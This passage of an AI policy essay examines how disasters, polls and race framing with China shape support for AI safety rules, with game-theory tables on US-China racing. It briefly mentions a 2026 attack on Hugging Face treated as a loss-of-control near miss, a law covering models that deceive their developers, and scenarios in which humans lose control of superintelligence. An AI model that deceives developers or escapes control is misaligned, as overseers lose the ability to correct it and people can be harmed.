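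Three Mile Island also changed opinion less than people often assume. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, found that the accident did not erode support for nuclear power. Opposition to a nearby nuclear plant had already grown before the accident, and the review found virtually no further change shortly afterwards. Gallup recorded a rise in such opposition from 45% in 1976 to 73% in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. Comparing only those two polls could easily lead someone to overstate the effect of Three Mile Island.

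The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 had a much longer effect. An earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at three Japanese reactors. Polls from the following month differ on how far opinion had moved. In one, 41% of Japanese people wanted less nuclear power or none, and 51% wanted to keep the current amount. By November, about 70% wanted less or none, according to a poll by the national broadcaster NHK. *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion* connects this change with critical newspaper reports and dozens of books about safety failures and misconduct in the nuclear industry. Learning about these problems may have affected opinion as much as the accident itself.

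The Asahi Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, has asked every year since 2013 whether the country should restart its idle reactors. For the first ten years, roughly 30% were in favour and 50% to 60% were against. In February 2023 supporters led for the first time, by 51% to 42%, and a year later they led by 50% to 35%. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* gives rising energy costs after Russia invaded Ukraine as one reason for the reversal.

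Nuclear policy has taken longer to recover than public opinion. Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the disaster, and by December 2025 it had restarted only 14 of the 33 reactors that could still operate, according to the German broadcaster DW. An accident can lead to restrictions that remain after most people have stopped supporting them.

The effect also varied by country. UKERC's *Survey into public perceptions of nuclear energy* describes research that found trust in nuclear safety and regulation fell significantly in Japan, while British attitudes did not change significantly. A serious AI accident in one country might likewise do little to advance safety rules in another, though people everywhere may feel closer to an accident involving software they use.

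### Rules for chatbots and children

The harm AI chatbots can do to children is much easier to see than catastrophic risk. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and his father testified before a Senate subcommittee the next month. OpenAI soon introduced parental controls. In October, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed for personal conversation and company.

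Newsom had signed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, two weeks earlier.

| | SB 243, on companion chatbots | SB 53, on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the law | Deaths that families blamed on chatbots | None on the scale the law addresses |
| Main duties | Respond safely to users with suicidal thoughts, and remind children that they are talking to AI | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
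| Who can sue over breaches of the main duties | People the breach has injured | The state's attorney general |

SB 243 benefits individuals directly, as disaster relief does. A parent can check whether a chatbot gives a child the required reminders, but almost nobody outside an AI company can tell whether its safety plan is any good.

The Raine case gave parents an example of a danger many of them already feared. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed people in five countries in June 2025, before the case became public, and found that 69% of parents worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI and 52% worried about a friendship. In their later American test, messages about children worked about equally well however the researchers worded them, while messages about extinction ranked last.

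California did not adopt the strictest proposed rule even when the harm was visible. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed another bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared the bill would amount to a ban on children using them. He had also rejected the stricter approach to catastrophic risk the year before. A state senator had introduced SB 243 months before the Raines sued, so their case cannot have prompted the bill, though it may have helped it pass.

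### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. In Ohio, four communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres.

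These places were not typical of the country. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens had started more than half of the measures, so many of the votes took place where opponents were already organised. It puts the overall vote against data centres at 77%. Opposition is lower nationally but has risen quickly. A July 2026 survey of 1,100 likely voters found that 63% opposed data centres in or near their community, up from 42% the previous December (Emerson College Polling, *Opposition to data centers growing*).

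Personal experience of higher bills probably does not explain most of this rise. Opposition grew by 27 points among people with postgraduate degrees, to 79%, but by only nine points among people with a high school education, to 37%. People with less education tend to have lower incomes, so higher bills should affect them most. News coverage and local campaigns may have had more influence, though the margins of error for the education groups are larger than for the whole survey.

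In Texas, James Talarico called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa, who was running for governor, called for a moratorium, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Both won, but Democrats generally did very well that night, so data centres may not have decided either race.

A ban on data centres is preventive, like an AI safety rule, but voters can more easily see what it prevents. They can picture the noise, water use and strain on the electricity grid, while the cost of a ban is jobs and tax revenue that a town never receives. With a testing rule for AI models, the cost is easier to see than the harm it prevents.

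The votes show that Americans will restrict the AI industry before it harms them personally, but not that they will vote for protection against catastrophic risk. None of the worries Trapnell lists is about AI systems behaving dangerously. A town's ban may also just move a data centre elsewhere, where companies can train the same models.

### Did the AI incidents of 2026 move opinion?

The summer 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the closest thing yet to a focusing event for loss of control, but most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it. The reported jump in AI's salience came only after Coxon's resignation in September.

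No poll isolates the effect of the attack, but the timing suggests that most people who heard about it at all did so through the September warnings. Journalists had no victims to interview or wreckage to film. The effects of Three Mile Island were also hard to see, but that accident made the front pages immediately.

The attack had a greater effect on people inside the industry, including Amodei, who partly based his call for a slowdown on it. An incident can therefore influence AI policy through experts and executives before most voters know about it. This is closer to Culpepper's quiet politics than to the public outrage over the Exxon Valdez.

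A more harmful incident would get more attention, but it might not increase support for prevention. In Gilens and colleagues' survey, personal experience of a disaster did not predict support for preventing disasters. Fukushima suggests that a national catastrophe can still change the views of people far from it.

### Can incident reports and tests make the risk visible?

If voters fail to reward prevention because they don't hear about it, governments could try to show them the risk before a disaster. Aviation regulators learn from near misses as well as crashes, and American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to a NASA programme since 1976. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so a change in their number shows up much sooner.

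In the invented example, suppose that the 1% yearly chance of disaster comes from ten near misses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster:

10 × 0.001 = 0.01

If a rule cut near misses from ten a year to five, there would be about 20 in a presidential term instead of 40, and voters could see that difference before the next election. The risk of disaster would fall from 1% to 0.5% a year, but confirming that by counting disasters would take centuries.

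This reasoning assumes that near misses stay equally dangerous. As AI systems become more capable, near misses could become rarer but each more likely to turn into a disaster. Reports can also increase because companies get better at spotting problems, so a safer industry may look more dangerous at first.

California's SB 53 will not give the public much of this information. Companies send their incident reports to the state, which keeps them confidential and is due to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. They must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It is therefore unclear whether they would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Stricter reporting rules would help officials more than voters, who would learn about near misses only if the state published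 individual cases and journalists explained them.

Publishing test results could reveal dangers even earlier. Crash tests let car buyers compare models before anyone has an accident, and AI companies already publish some results of tests for dangerous abilities. But companies that run their own tests can choose which ones to emphasise, so outside evaluators would make the results more credible. Unlike a car buyer, though, someone worried about a dangerous AI model can't avoid the risk by choosing a different one.

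Reports and tests may reassure people instead of alarming them. If a company catches a problem before it does any damage, some people will conclude that existing safeguards are good enough. After Three Mile Island, most Americans criticised how the authorities and the industry had handled the accident, but most still believed that nuclear power's safety problems could be solved.

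## Does the idea of a race with China reduce public support for safety rules?

Opponents of safety rules often argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. This is an example of race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between states that one side will win. This framing probably reduces support for rules. In one poll, more people wanted limits on AI than wanted the fastest possible development, but the gap shrank by 30 points after the pollster raised the threat from China. Limits still stayed ahead, and cautious options have also led in other polls that named China.

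Most of the evidence comes from comparing answers to differently worded questions. The main randomised experiment, from 2018, measured support for military investment and for cooperation with China, not for safety rules.

### How much do Americans care about leading?

Many Americans call U.S. leadership in AI very important when pollsters ask only about leadership. In spring 2025 the research institute RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or higher. When asked how concerned they would be if China led, 38% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or higher. RAND initiated the survey and funded it from operating income and philanthropic gifts.

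People more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that worry about China's AI comes from broader views of China rather than fears about the technology. If so, facts about AI may do little to change that worry.

Pew Research Center, whose main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts, offered answer options in words instead of numbers. In its *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54% to 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more likely to do so than people under 30 (56% to 26%).

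RAND's survey can't show that the public considers winning the race a top national priority, because respondents could have given a 10 to any number of other goals. RAND still concluded that the public appears to agree with the White House that it should be one. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll is a better guide to priorities because AP-NORC asked about six aims for the government's approach to AI. Competing with China came last, according to Fortune, below economic growth and limiting environmental harm.

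Republicans in that poll gave competition with other countries more weight than Democrats did. But Labow reports that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to promote innovation. Appeals to beat China may therefore divide voters by party more than appeals to technological progress.

Few Americans think their country is ahead of China in AI. In Pew's survey, 12% said the United States was more advanced in developing AI, 36% said China was, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. President Trump argues that the United States leads and must stay ahead, but most Americans don't share the premise that it leads. It is unclear whether this weakens his argument, because someone who thinks China is already winning may see less to lose from safety rules, or may think the United States has no time for them.

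### Would people accept falling behind?

These questions present leading without a trade-off, so they don't measure what people would give up for it. Gallup asked about the trade-off between speed and safety rules in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development at the expense of those rules.

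In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% wanted both the lead and the rules. The SCSP had no obvious interest in finding so much support for rules, which makes the result more credible. But neither the choice the survey offered nor Quinnipiac University's question about independent safety standards mentioned China. The survey's choice also combined AI safety with data security, which people may want for unrelated reasons.

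*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports a March 2025 survey by Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups. In the survey, 62% of voters wanted strict rules to make AI "safe and fair" even if these slowed innovation, and 20% wanted fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness. In a separate question about China, 65% thought it was worth trying to preserve the American lead, including 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats.

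In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it, even given that risk.

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious approach to AI, polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024 and gave the results to TIME. 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Someone who cared only about national security could have chosen it, so the result is weak evidence that Americans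 are willing to fall behind other countries.

In another question from that poll, which mentioned China, half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and strict tests that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Another 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. But the cautious option assumed that the United States was ahead and could restrain everyone else, so again respondents could choose it without accepting a Chinese lead.

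Napolitan News Service (2026), the pollster Scott Rasmussen's organisation, found a much closer result in a survey of 1,000 registered voters that it paid for in March 2026. When asked which was the bigger risk, 43% chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader, and 23% were not sure.

The table puts these questions in order of the gap between the two sides.

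| Poll | What caution might cost, according to the question | Chose caution | Chose speed or fewer rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup with the SCSP, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% | 71 points |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% | 42 points |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A decisive advantage over China | 50% | 23% | 27 points |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China might become the leader | 43% | 33% | 10 points |

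The gap is smaller in the two polls that named China, and smallest where the question presented a Chinese lead as a consequence of strict rules. But the questions also differ in other ways. Napolitan asked about risks rather than policies, and someone who fears that strict regulation would help China may still support a moderate testing rule. Swartz found majority support for stricter rules in a question that mentioned much the same drawback, which also suggests that China is not the only thing affecting these answers.

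Sponsors can also understate how much people care about the race. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens. AI guardrails had more support in the poll than the view that it was important for America to lead China in technology, but a person can support both.

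Many voters may not accept that they have to choose between domestic safety rules and a lead over China. Holding China back is one way to keep the lead without loosening the rules. A majority in Change Research's 2025 survey wanted to slow China's AI development, according to Swartz, and 63% in the 2024 poll reported by TIME wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that majorities of both parties favoured export controls.

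Working with allies is another way to pursue both leadership and regulation. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies and 14% on its own. These options don't fully remove the trade-off, since rules might still slow American companies more than export controls slow Chinese ones, but they help explain why so many people want both.

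### What happens when a pollster raises China?

The clearest sign that race framing changes opinion comes from a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project associated with former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The poll asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development or policies that allowed it, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

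| Preferred policy | Before considering China | After considering China |
|---|---|---|
| Limit AI development in the United States | 66% | 50% |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |

Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points and support for limits fell by 16, so the gap between them shrank from 47 points to 17. The project concluded that the threat from China could soften support for restrictions but rapid development remained a minority position.

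The poll had no control group, and some people may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested that the pollster expected a different one. They also considered an argument for speed without a counterargument, such as that a careless race could cause an accident in either country. The 14-point shift may therefore overstate the effect of a single mention of China in an ordinary debate. But voters hear the argument repeatedly from politicians they trust, and a one-off poll can't reproduce that.

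In the same poll, 43% agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, but only 23% of Generation Z, the youngest voters, agreed. This fits Pew's finding that younger adults care less about leading in AI, so describing AI development as a race may have less effect on them.

Distrust of China was much more widespread. Some 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% trusted it a great deal. Many Americans also seem to expect US–China relations to stay difficult. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, only 5% thought AI would affect them positively.

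Distrust of China is a more direct objection to a treaty than to domestic rules. If China cheated on a treaty, the United States would have slowed down for nothing, but a test that catches a dangerous American model protects Americans whatever China does. At least 24% of respondents distrusted China and still preferred limits after considering the threat. The project's questions covered trust but not inspections, so the result can't show how many people would support a treaty that let each side check on the other.

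Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report another result from Gallup's work with the SCSP. More people opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons (48%) than supported it (39%). When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%.

Support for the weapons also rose by 14 points, but in this case that created a majority. People may see more reason to match a rival's weapons than its general pace of AI development. This could matter for safety rules if politicians describe all advanced AI as a weapon, although Gallup did not test that.

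### A randomised test of arms-race messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of the Center for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford, tested race messages in 2018 on 2,000 Americans. They describe the experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other military and political uses. A control group read nothing more. The other three groups, of about 500 people each, also read one short news article:

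- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official from the National Security Council.
- The article on the risks of an arms race warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

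Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

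On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. Their answers to one were almost unrelated to their answers to the other (a correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). Among those who wanted cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment.

The articles had little effect. The nationalist one did not clearly change support for military investment or cooperation, and none of the others clearly changed support for cooperation. The article that quoted Musk did lower agreement with military investment, and its readers were slightly more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives (a correlation of −0.12, compared with −0.06 in the control group).

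Zhang and Dafoe report that support for military investment fell by "27%", but they do not give the unit, and their supporting tables do not list the estimate. The figure most likely means 0.27 points on a five-point scale, or about 7% of the distance from strong disagreement to strong agreement, because they were comparing average levels of agreement and used five-point scales elsewhere in the survey. It would be a mistake to read it as 27 percentage points, as if more than a quarter of people had changed sides.

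There is also some reason to doubt the effect itself. Two articles warned of catastrophic war, but only one of them reduced support for military investment. Hawking's appeal to common humanity may have weakened the warning, or the difference may be partly luck. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% test about a quarter of the time:

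1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that campaigners who want to reduce support for an arms race need to explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not test an article that explained the trade-off directly.

The experiment does not contradict the shift that America's New Majority Project found, because even Zhang and Dafoe's control group had read about an arms race. The experiment therefore measured the effect of further messages, not the effect of mentioning a race in the first place. If the opening text had already made people think competitively, the nationalist article would have had less additional effect. To find the effect on safety rules, researchers would have to ask one random group about a specific rule without mentioning China, and ask another about the same rule after telling them it might help China.

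Opinion may also have changed since 2018, when few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation. But the belief that Chinese AI research is at least as good as American research seems to be older than the recent debate. Zhang and Dafoe asked half their respondents to rate American AI research and half to rate Chinese research. Of those rating American research, 46% called it above average or best in the world, compared with 52% of those rating Chinese research.

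In 2018, respondents' average estimate of the chance that the two countries could cooperate ranged from 40% to 48%, depending on the issue. It was lowest for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, and highest for making AI systems follow human values. These figures are hard to compare with the 74% who later distrusted China, because people can think a deal is possible and still doubt that China would keep it.

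*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a newer post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which 42 members of the forum's Telegram channel estimated the chance of four kinds of US–China cooperation. About half first imagined being president during a crisis in which China had made an AI breakthrough, and this group gave higher estimates. The experiment is far too small to settle much, and its participants already took an unusual interest in AI risk. It also measured what they expected governments to do, not what they wanted. The result is at least a reason to test whether a vivid crisis makes people more open to an agreement, as well as whether it makes them want to race.

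### What do people in China think?

Chinese people appear to support AI regulation in general, but there is little evidence that they would accept slower development for safety. In the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, Chinese respondents had no clear preference for safety over innovation. They also preferred national to international rules, which is discouraging for a treaty, though people may prefer national rules in general and still accept a particular agreement with Washington.

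Surveys in China are harder to interpret than American ones. The Chinese government already regulates AI, so respondents who say that AI needs regulation, or that the government should make the rules, are agreeing with official policy, and some may do so because it is the safe answer. Asking them to choose between safety and innovation is less sensitive because the government promotes both, but they may still try to guess which answer it prefers.

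Sampling is another problem because online surveys miss people who are not online and often include too many city dwellers and graduates. Some researchers do not aim for a national sample. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared how people in Germany and China weigh AI's risks and benefits. Its researchers chose the two countries because they had convenient access to participants there. A study like this can explore how people reason about AI, but it can't reliably estimate what share of the Chinese public holds a given view.

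Larger surveys do not necessarily cover the race. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, but it measured support for military AI. Gallup's American results suggest that people's views on AI weapons are a poor guide to their views on safety rules.

Pollsters could most usefully ask Chinese people whether they would want stricter rules even if the United States took the lead as a result, the counterpart of the question Change Research asked Americans. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals did not include that consequence. The answer would matter less directly in Beijing than in Washington, because China's leaders do not face competitive elections. But it could show American voters whether Chinese people also feel they are in a race, and whether they too would put safety first.

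## How does a perceived race change what governments can justify at home?

A government that believes it is in an AI race can easily justify rules that hold its rival back, such as export controls. It has a much harder time justifying rules that slow its own companies while the rival carries on, even if most voters want them. Two countries can therefore keep racing even when both would rather slow down. Whether the United States and China are in this position depends partly on what each would gain by winning, and experts disagree about that.

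In September 2026 the two governments agreed in writing to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree to slow anything down.

### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to slow AI development or race. The table gives invented payoffs, with country A's first in each cell and country B's second. A higher number means a better outcome for that country, counting wealth, military strength and the risk of disaster.

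| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both slow. But a country that slows alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to slow. If that chance is p, its expected payoffs are:

slowing: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Slowing is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p, the chance that the other country slows, must be above two-thirds. If each country thinks that chance is even, slowing has an expected payoff of 2 and racing 2.5. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if both had slowed. Each then sees the other racing, which seems to confirm its suspicion.

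Neither government has to be aggressive for this to happen. A government may even know that its rival would like to slow down and still race because it suspects the rival doesn't trust it.

Better information can help. If inspections revealed cheating early enough, a country that had slowed alone could partly catch up and get 1 instead of 0. Slowing would then be better whenever p was above one-half.

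The conclusion changes if the payoff from racing alone is more than 4. If it is 5, the expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is greater than 4p for any probability p. Each country then does better by racing, even if it is certain that the other will slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it. An agreement would need penalties or inspections that made cheating less rewarding. If they cut the payoff from racing alone back to 3, the countries would be in the first game again.

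Real governments choose repeatedly and can slow down a little, so they have chances to test each other that this game leaves out. Some domestic safety rules also cause very little delay, so adopting one isn't the same as slowing down alone.

### How much is winning worth?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The last column of the table applies each group's prediction to the game.

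| Doctrine | Prediction | Payoff from racing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The first country to build superintelligence can cheaply disarm all the others | Far above 4 |
| Extinction | Humans lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it | Disastrous for the country that races too |
| Replacement | AI takes over much human work but gives no country decisive military power | Similar to an ordinary commercial lead |

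The dominance doctrine depends on AI taking over AI research. A country whose systems improve themselves would pull further ahead every month, so even a small lead could become impossible to close. It could then use its AI to develop new weapons, or missile defences good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. Believers also assume that the winner could control its AI.

People who believe the extinction doctrine often expect equally fast progress but don't think anyone can control superintelligence. If a race by either country would leave both with a payoff of 0, and each would get 4 if both slowed down, then racing has an expected payoff of 0. Slowing has an expected payoff of 4p, where p is the chance that the other country also slows, so slowing is better whenever p is above 0. Two officials who distrust China equally can therefore take opposite positions on a slowdown because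 they disagree about whether anyone can control superintelligence.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race has three dangers: a country might lose it, it might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of AI. On war, they point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge who is ahead. A government that fears a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may also be quicker to use force in a crisis, even if the fear is unfounded.

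Some experts doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. They also cite others who expect spies to erase any lead.

### Deals that leaders can sell at home

The game treats each country as a single player. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Leaders bargain with each other, but each needs consent from people at home who could block a deal, such as legislators, party factions or a powerful industry. Putnam called the deals that would win this consent a leader's "win-set". Two governments can reach agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

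Suppose the US Senate would approve a slowdown only if inspectors could enter Chinese data centres, and China's leadership would approve one only if the US lifted its limits on chip exports. If neither side will accept the other's condition, no deal is possible, even if both presidents want one. A formal US treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and most Americans do not trust China's government to keep an agreement to limit AI.

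Race framing narrows the range of international agreements that could win domestic approval in the United States, because it makes a concession look like a defeat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example from spring 2026. Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

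Chinese leaders have a similar problem with American proposals. In September 2026 Amodei wanted the two countries to agree on a speed limit for AI, but also wanted the United States to keep refusing to sell China advanced chips. An official in Beijing could easily see this as a request to accept second place. According to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

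An international deal can also make a domestic policy possible. Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Both promises were controversial at home, but some officials in each government already wanted the policy, and the deal helped them win the argument. An AI agreement could have the same effect on safety rules. If China accepted a testing requirement, American companies could no longer object that their Chinese rivals faced none.

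### How officials and companies have used the race

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military purposes, surveillance and propaganda. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which 61 others signed.

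The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in ...". It calls for agencies to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction and discourage state AI regulation. It still includes some safety work, such as federal evaluation of advanced models for national security risks and research on how to control AI systems. Both are easy to defend in a race because they protect the country without requiring companies to wait.

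American companies had been making similar arguments for years. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

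Officials have also used the race to justify government intervention. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because some officials believed that the first country to build human-level AI would gain lasting dominance. Several of Trump's officials and advisers do not think such AI is close. David Sacks defines winning as having the world run on American technology, so he would rather have Chinese AI systems use American chips than push China into making its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agrees. Politicians can use the same race to argue for or against export controls, so invoking it does little to show which policy would work.

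This history comes from Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation also funded two of the research organisations that influenced Biden's policy. The companies' public statements are easy to check, but they do not show that the race argument changed anyone's vote. The argument did not stop California and New York from passing safety laws, or save the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025.

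Talk of a race may have had an effect in China too. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but in the game the effect it describes would count as a loss of trust, because a government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to think it will not slow down.

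### Would deregulation make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He does not dispute that there is a race, but he argues that giving up oversight would fail even as a national security policy, because it rests on three assumptions he considers false.

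The first is that a lead will last. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that fast, a country that drops its safety rules gets only a brief advantage. However, believers in the dominance doctrine think a lead of a few months could be enough once AI is doing the research, and we can't tell whether they are right from past gaps between chatbots.

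The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri points out that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Much of the research is on environmental regulation, and one review found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. That is reasonable evidence about disclosure and testing rules for AI, though AI companies differ from factories. It is weak evidence about a pause, which would slow development by design.

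Finally, Abiri disputes the assumption among supporters of deregulation that moving faster makes a country more secure. He thinks it would leave everyone more exposed, first to cyberattacks and disinformation, later to biological weapons made with AI's help, and eventually to systems that no one can control. His argument is strongest here, because a dangerous model can harm the country that built it whatever its rivals do.

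Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race to decisive superiority misrepresents what China is doing and could become true if enough people act on it. However, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will reach a point where a leader could gain a lasting advantage.

There is good evidence that China's official priorities differ from Silicon Valley's. Transformer reports that AI+, the country's main AI strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has made no concerted effort to gather computing power in one place, which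 a national project to build general AI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence.

But China can compete without a national project. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI, and since 2017 the Chinese government has aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. A secret military programme would not appear in a published strategy. Governments can also change their plans much faster than they can build data centres, so American officials have reason to consider what China could do as well as what it says it wants.

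Even if competition is real, some rules would shrink a country's lead more than others. Suppose the United States leads by six months. A rule that holds back each new model for a month of testing would reduce the lead to five months and keep it there, as long as the company kept working on the next model during the testing. A rule that slowed progress by a quarter would shrink the lead by three months every year and eliminate it in two years. Fear of losing the race is a much better argument against the second rule than the first, but opponents of regulation often use it against both.

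An American slowdown might also slow China. If Chinese companies catch up mainly by learning from American models, they will have less to learn from when American progress slows. The more they rely on their own research, the less the slowdown will affect them.

### Do warnings about AI's power encourage rivals?

Some people who worry about AI fear that warnings can make the race worse. An investor or general who hears that superintelligence could take over the world may conclude that they should build it first.

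Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later decided the warning was a sales pitch. The episode shows that someone tried to use fear of a rival to raise money, but not that it worked.

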